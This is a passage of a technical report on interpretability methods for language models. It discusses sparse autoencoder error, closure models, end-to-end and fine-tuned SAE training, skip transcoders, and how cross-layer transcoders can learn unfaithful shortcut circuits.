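The test for a closure model trains a network to predict the closure term C from the current layer's features z(n), including those at earlier token positions. A test for memory would add a second predictor that also receives z(n−1), then others that also receive z(n−2), z(n−3) and so on. The improvement in accuracy on new text from each added layer measures how much earlier layers contribute beyond the current layer.

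Moreau and colleagues proved that adding variables can't increase the irreducible error. So if a predictor with more layers does worse on new text, the cause is its training or a shortage of data.

The comparison needs another control. The residual stream changes only gradually between layers, so the SAE at the previous layer describes nearly the same activation. Its features might capture what the current SAE missed simply because its dictionary is different. To test this, the researcher could train a second SAE on the current layer and measure how much its features improve the prediction. Suppose z(n) alone predicts 40% of the variance in C, adding the previous layer's features raises this to 55%, and adding the second SAE's features instead raises it to 53%. Nearly all of the apparent memory would then come from having two dictionaries, and a larger or better SAE would provide most of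 the benefit.

The predictor must also be fairly simple. The tokens of a prompt determine every activation in the model, and the features at an early layer contain a lot of information about the tokens. A large enough network could therefore learn to repeat the model's computation from those features and predict C almost perfectly, regardless of what the SAEs missed. Such a network would be a copy of the model rather than a closure for its features. Linear predictors are a sensible starting point, followed by networks much smaller than the layers they span.

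The pattern of improvements would be more informative than the total. If they shrink quickly with distance, as with s = 0.5, a description that covers two or three layers at a time might be nearly closed. If they stay level, as with s = 1, no short window would be enough. If they are close to zero throughout, the earlier features add nothing that a simple predictor can use, and the error's effect must come either from content that never passed through the features or from computation too complicated for that predictor.

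Engels and colleagues tried to predict the SAE error from earlier components, and each component accounted for at most about 10% of it. This is mild evidence against the error acting like memory, but they tested components one at a time, went back only one layer, and predicted the error rather than its effect.

The relative-clause prompts would be a good place to start. In the published circuit, attention brings information about the subject to the last word at layer 16. If the errors there hold partial results computed from features, features at layers 11 to 17, including those on the subject, should improve predictions of the closure term for the plural-subject features at layers 18 and 19. A second SAE at the current layer shouldn't help as much. If it does, the errors probably hold ordinary concepts that the first SAE missed.

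## Can a better choice of features remove the problem?

Researchers have tried two ways to remedy SAE error. One is to choose features whose omissions have little effect on the model. The other is to keep the features and add a rule that estimates the effect of what they omit. If the rule uses only the features, it is a closure model. Both remedies reduce the error's effect on the model, but a smaller error doesn't guarantee that the features describe how the model works.

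### Training on the model's predictions

Ordinary SAE training minimises the squared length of e, so it favours whatever makes activations vary most, whether or not later layers use it. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) instead ran the substitution test throughout training. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained the SAEs to minimise the resulting KL divergence in the model's predictions plus a sparsity penalty. They call this end-to-end training.

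The comparison between end-to-end and ordinary SAEs used the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 6, with dictionaries of 46,080 features. For L0 between 50 and 300, end-to-end SAEs raised the loss by less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs with the same L0. Just below that range, an ordinary SAE with about 43 active features raised the loss by 0.228 nats, and an end-to-end SAE with about 40 raised it by 0.099. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but giving the ordinary SAEs a larger dictionary or twice as much data did not noticeably help.

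However, when Braun and colleagues compared SAEs that raised the loss by similar amounts, the end-to-end SAE left the activations at every later layer much further from their original values than the standard SAE did. Two end-to-end training runs also learned quite different features. Apparently, many sets of features can lead to the same predictions through different computations in the model.

To discourage such detours, Braun and colleagues added a penalty on the squared difference between the original and altered activations at all later layers. SAEs trained this way learned similar features in separate runs and preserved later activations about as well as ordinary SAEs. One with about 37 active features raised the loss by 0.124 nats, so it kept most of the gain.

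A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that the features are better. In the earlier example, a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), with a at 0.9 and an unresolved b of 0.3 or −0.3. An ordinary SAE with no feature for b would reconstruct a + b as 0.9. An SAE trained to match the neuron's output would do better to return 1.1, which makes the neuron output 0.1, as the best closure does. This halves the squared error in the output but raises the squared error in the reconstruction from 0.09 to 0.13. The SAE's features still carry no information about b. Its decoder just includes an average correction for b, which amounts to a hidden closure model.

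### A short fine-tune does most of the work

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs in the ordinary way and changed the objective only for the last 25 million tokens, to

½(‖e‖² + α·KL)

The factor α rescales the KL term on each batch so that both loss terms are equally large. The loss gap is the rise in loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and this short fine-tune closed 20% to 50% of it. On Gemma 2 2B, the fine-tune matched or beat full end-to-end training at k = 40, 80 and 160 in about half the time, but did worse at k = 20.

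Braun and colleagues' reduction of more than 55% isn't directly comparable. They used a different model and an L1 penalty, so some of the reduction may have come from correcting shrinkage.

Much simpler corrections, such as a linear map or a small MLP placed after the encoder, gave about 60% of the gain from Karvonen's fine-tune. Adjusting the SAE with a rank-2 matrix, which can change the result along only two directions, gave more than half. Adding such corrections to the fine-tune gained little more, so Karvonen concluded that the fine-tune and the simpler corrections all fix the same easily corrected source of error.

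A map that uses only the encoder's output is a closure model, so Karvonen's result is some of the best evidence that a simple closure can close part of the loss gap. But the map achieves only 60% of the full fine-tune's 20–50% improvement, or 12–30% of the gap, and even the full fine-tune leaves at least half of the gap open.

The fine-tuned features were not consistently more useful either. On SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, fine-tuning helped some SAEs isolate individual concepts but made them worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. Karvonen suggests fine-tuning could also reduce the influence of error nodes in circuits. A lower loss makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because the decoder may have learned an average correction like the one in the neuron example.

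### Describing less text

An SAE can also miss fewer concepts by covering a narrower range of text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* notes that researchers found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs in Anthropic's general-purpose, 34-million-feature SAE, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them.

The clinical SAEs in that paper were trained on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, or roughly 50 million tokens. They explained 15–20% more of the variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs and recovered more of the model's loss. Their features included ones for taste sensations and infectious mononucleosis, whereas many of the medical features found in a Gemma Scope SAE were for common words such as "often" and "used".

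The paper calls the remaining error more purely nonlinear, partly because the nonlinear FVU was higher than in the general SAEs. But nonlinear FVU is measured against the variance of the activations, not of the error, so a higher value means that the nonlinear error is larger relative to the activations, not just a larger share of a smaller total error. Specialisation appears to remove linear error, as widening an SAE does, without reducing the nonlinear part.

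The improvement also applies only to text like the training data. A clinical SAE would presumably miss more when a medical conversation turned to law or computer code, and researchers often want to trace circuits on unusual prompts like these.

### A dense path around the features

Transcoders have a different target from SAEs, which can matter even when an SAE could represent its own target perfectly. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two on a network whose MLP outputs are, by construction, sparse sums of directions from a fixed dictionary. An SAE of the right size could reproduce these outputs exactly, and its task is easier because it receives the output it has to reproduce. The transcoders still did better on every metric at every sparsity setting tested. The paper attributes this to a difference between reconstructing a representation and approximating a computation.

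Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a linear path to the transcoder. In slightly simplified notation, their skip transcoder computes

f(x) = D·TopK(Wx + c) + Vx + b

Here x is the MLP's input, and the matrix V maps it directly to the output. The sparse features then need to account only for the part of the output that a linear map of x can't capture.

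The table compares skip transcoders with plain transcoders and with SAEs trained on MLP outputs. The loss increase is the percentage rise in cross-entropy when each one's output replaces the MLP's. The detection score measures how accurately a language model can tell which texts activate a feature, given an explanation of that feature.

| Model | k | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, transcoder | Loss increase, skip transcoder | Detection, SAE | Detection, skip transcoder |
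|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% | 67.2% | 81.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 0.49% | not tested | 0.43% | 72.7% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50% | not tested | 1.00% | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60% | not tested | 0.53% | 75.8% | 79.6% |

In every row, skip transcoders raised the loss the least and had the highest detection scores. On Pythia-160M, plain transcoders raised the loss more than SAEs did, so the skip transcoders' advantage in loss comes from their linear path.

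But this path takes the full activation as input, so it is not a closure model. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the activations (3, 4, 1) and (3, 4, −1) produce the same feature strengths, but the term Vx can give different outputs for them. No function of the feature strengths alone could do that. Some of the improvement may therefore come from passing along the content that the features miss.

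The path still has an advantage over an error node because V is the same for every prompt, so there is no need to record a new correction for each one. Paulo and colleagues expect circuit-tracing methods to handle the path because it is linear, but they left the analysis of what it carries to future work. Lindsey and colleagues found that a similar path in GPT-2 reduced the reconstruction error without improving replacement scores.

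Suppose the path instead took the feature strengths z as input, through a matrix M. The output would then contain Dz + Mz, which equals (D + M)z, so M would only change the features' decoder directions. A linear closure like this can do no more than correct a badly fitted decoder. To do more, a closure has to be nonlinear, for example by depending on particular combinations of features.

### Combinations of features

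In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) tested a closure of this kind, proposing that activations encode both which concepts are present and how they combine. For example, "surprise" might mean something different alongside "birthday" than alongside "diagnosis", and a sum of separate features could miss the difference.

The method predicts the SAE error from the feature strengths. It has a linear part and a part that depends on pairs of features, based on

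½[(Σ vᵢzᵢ)² − Σ (vᵢzᵢ)²]

Each vᵢ is a learned vector, and squaring is done entry by entry. Expanding the first square gives each feature's own square once and each pair's product twice. Subtracting the features' own squares and halving the result leaves vᵢvⱼzᵢzⱼ for each pair. This term is nonzero only when both features are active.

Claflin first trained an SAE with 50,000 features on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B and then trained the correction on its error. This reduced the reconstruction error by 23%, and about 95% of the correction came from the linear part. Training the SAE and the correction together reduced the reconstruction error by 41% and the KL divergence by 52%, compared with an ordinary SAE.

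The pairs contributed little to the joint model's improvement. The linear part alone reduced the KL divergence by 50.9%, the pairs alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%. Claflin emphasises that the pairs achieve a sixth of the total improvement with only 3% of the parameters, but nearly all of that sixth overlaps with the linear part's improvement.

The linear part has the same form as a decoder. If its inputs are the same active features, an ordinary SAE of the same size could in principle have made the same correction. The linear part's success might then mean that the ordinary SAE was undertrained, which is plausible after only five million training tokens. The added components also made up 32% of the joint model's parameters, which gave it an advantage over the SAE alone. Claflin acknowledges that much larger SAEs might learn some of these linear corrections.

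Claflin also found the combinations hard to interpret. The texts that activated them most strongly mainly featured closing brackets or words such as "that". Changing one selected combination affected the model's preference for formal and emotional words in a way that separate effects could not explain, but the evidence was modest (p = 0.027).

All of these results come from one layer of one model, run on 50-token passages from Wikipedia. They show that features can help predict the SAE error, but they provide little evidence that interactions between features are a large part of it. Claflin also predicted the error rather than the closure term.

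### The right output from the wrong mechanism

Even if one of these methods reduced the error to almost nothing, the features might still describe a different computation from the model's own. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, explains in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025) that this risk is greater for transcoders than for SAEs, because a transcoder has to imitate a computation, and different computations can produce the same results.

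Olah's example is a layer that outputs the absolute value of each entry of its input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learned almost exactly these two features for each entry. Olah then set 5% of the training inputs to a single vector, p, with 1 in its first three entries and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a feature that activated on p and wrote p to the output.

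The layer processes p like any other input, so this feature exists only in the transcoder. The transcoder learns it because the sparsity penalty favors using fewer active features, and this feature handles p alone while the correct method needs three.

Suppose the invented feature writes p multiplied by ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). When the input is p, its output is correct. If the second entry falls from 1 to 0.5, the true output becomes (1, 0.5, 1), but the feature alone gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). An interpreter would wrongly conclude that the three entries affect one another.

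Olah suggests comparing the derivatives of the transcoder and the real layer as well as their outputs. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of these derivatives, which measure how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Penalising the difference between the two Jacobians removed the invented feature in this example, though some other features remained slightly distorted. Olah calls the work very preliminary and warns that superposition probably blurs a real layer's Jacobian, so an exact match may be undesirable.

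Olah argues that an ordinary transcoder can differ from the model's computation only to a limited extent, because it has to match the model's output after every layer. Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom to differ because one feature can contribute to the outputs of several layers.

### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small model with a known mechanism. The model has four inputs, each 1 for true or −1 for false, and decides whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. Its first layer computes

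h₁ = ReLU(a − b − 1), h₂ = ReLU(b − a − 1)

h₃ = ReLU(c − d − 1), h₄ = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and its second layer combines the results:

y = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄ − 1)

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly using only eight features, all at the first layer, which acted as a lookup table. Four of them activated on the four inputs for which the answer is true and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four cancelled outputs when one of the two conditions was false. Separate transcoders for each layer also reproduced the outputs perfectly, but they kept the intermediate step.

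Suppose a and c are true and b and d are false. Then h₁, h₃ and y are all 1. If we set h₁ to zero before the second layer runs, the real model's output changes to 0. The cross-layer transcoder still outputs 1, because its output comes directly from features computed from the original inputs, and its graph contains no path from h₁ to y.

The description does as well as possible on the other measures in this report. Its error is zero, so it needs no error nodes and would have a perfect replacement score. It is also closed, because the features at the first layer determine everything that follows.

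A reader objected that a single layer could compute the whole function, and asked whether it mattered which circuit a researcher saw. The researchers replied that the real model uses two steps, and that a transcoder is meant to show how the model solves the task, not just to reproduce its answers.

Another reader asked for inputs on which the transcoder and the model gave different answers, such as values other than 1 and −1. To this reader, a wrong mechanism mattered only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers welcomed the test but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement, because two different methods of multiplying numbers can give the same answer on every input. The change to h₁ narrows this disagreement by showing that the wrong mechanism can lead to a wrong prediction even on a familiar input, once someone intervenes inside the model.

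### Why training rewards the shortcut

The shortcut reduces the sparsity penalty because a feature incurs most of it when it becomes active, and writing to additional layers adds little. A common version of the penalty depends on the length of the feature's concatenated decoder vectors. Four decoder vectors of length 1 have a joint length of 2, so one feature that writes to four layers incurs half the penalty of four separate features of the same strength.

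The researchers proposed adding the lengths separately, which would raise the penalty to 4, but they had not tested this. A reader tried a similar change on Qwen3 models and saw little difference in how active features were distributed across layers.

Cross-layer transcoders trained on language models show signs of the same shortcut. In one trained on GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders showed no such imbalance. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the cross-layer transcoder's contributions to the predicted token came from the first two layers, while those of per-layer transcoders were spread fairly evenly across the model.

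The two types of transcoder can also suggest different explanations for the same prediction. Given "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from a common software licence, Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". The cross-layer graph suggests that the model simply memorised the phrase. The per-layer graph also contains general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Reversing them made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

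These experiments are evidence that the model uses some general knowledge of grammar here. They don't prove that the cross-layer graph is wrong, because nobody knows the model's true mechanism, and the researchers acknowledge that the intermediate step might be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a cross-layer transcoder that can divide a fixed number of active features unevenly among layers. During training it learned to give the intermediate layers a larger share, and its graphs had higher replacement and completeness scores. Having more features in those layers might make skipped steps less common, but the scores can't show this, because the lookup table in the small model would also have perfect scores.

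A small error and a correct mechanism are therefore separate requirements, and a description can also meet the second without meeting the first. If the per-layer transcoders for the small model lacked a feature for h₁, they would make errors on some inputs, but their graph could still correctly show the second layer combining the other intermediate results. Measuring the error can show that a description is missing something, but checking the mechanism requires intervening in the original model.
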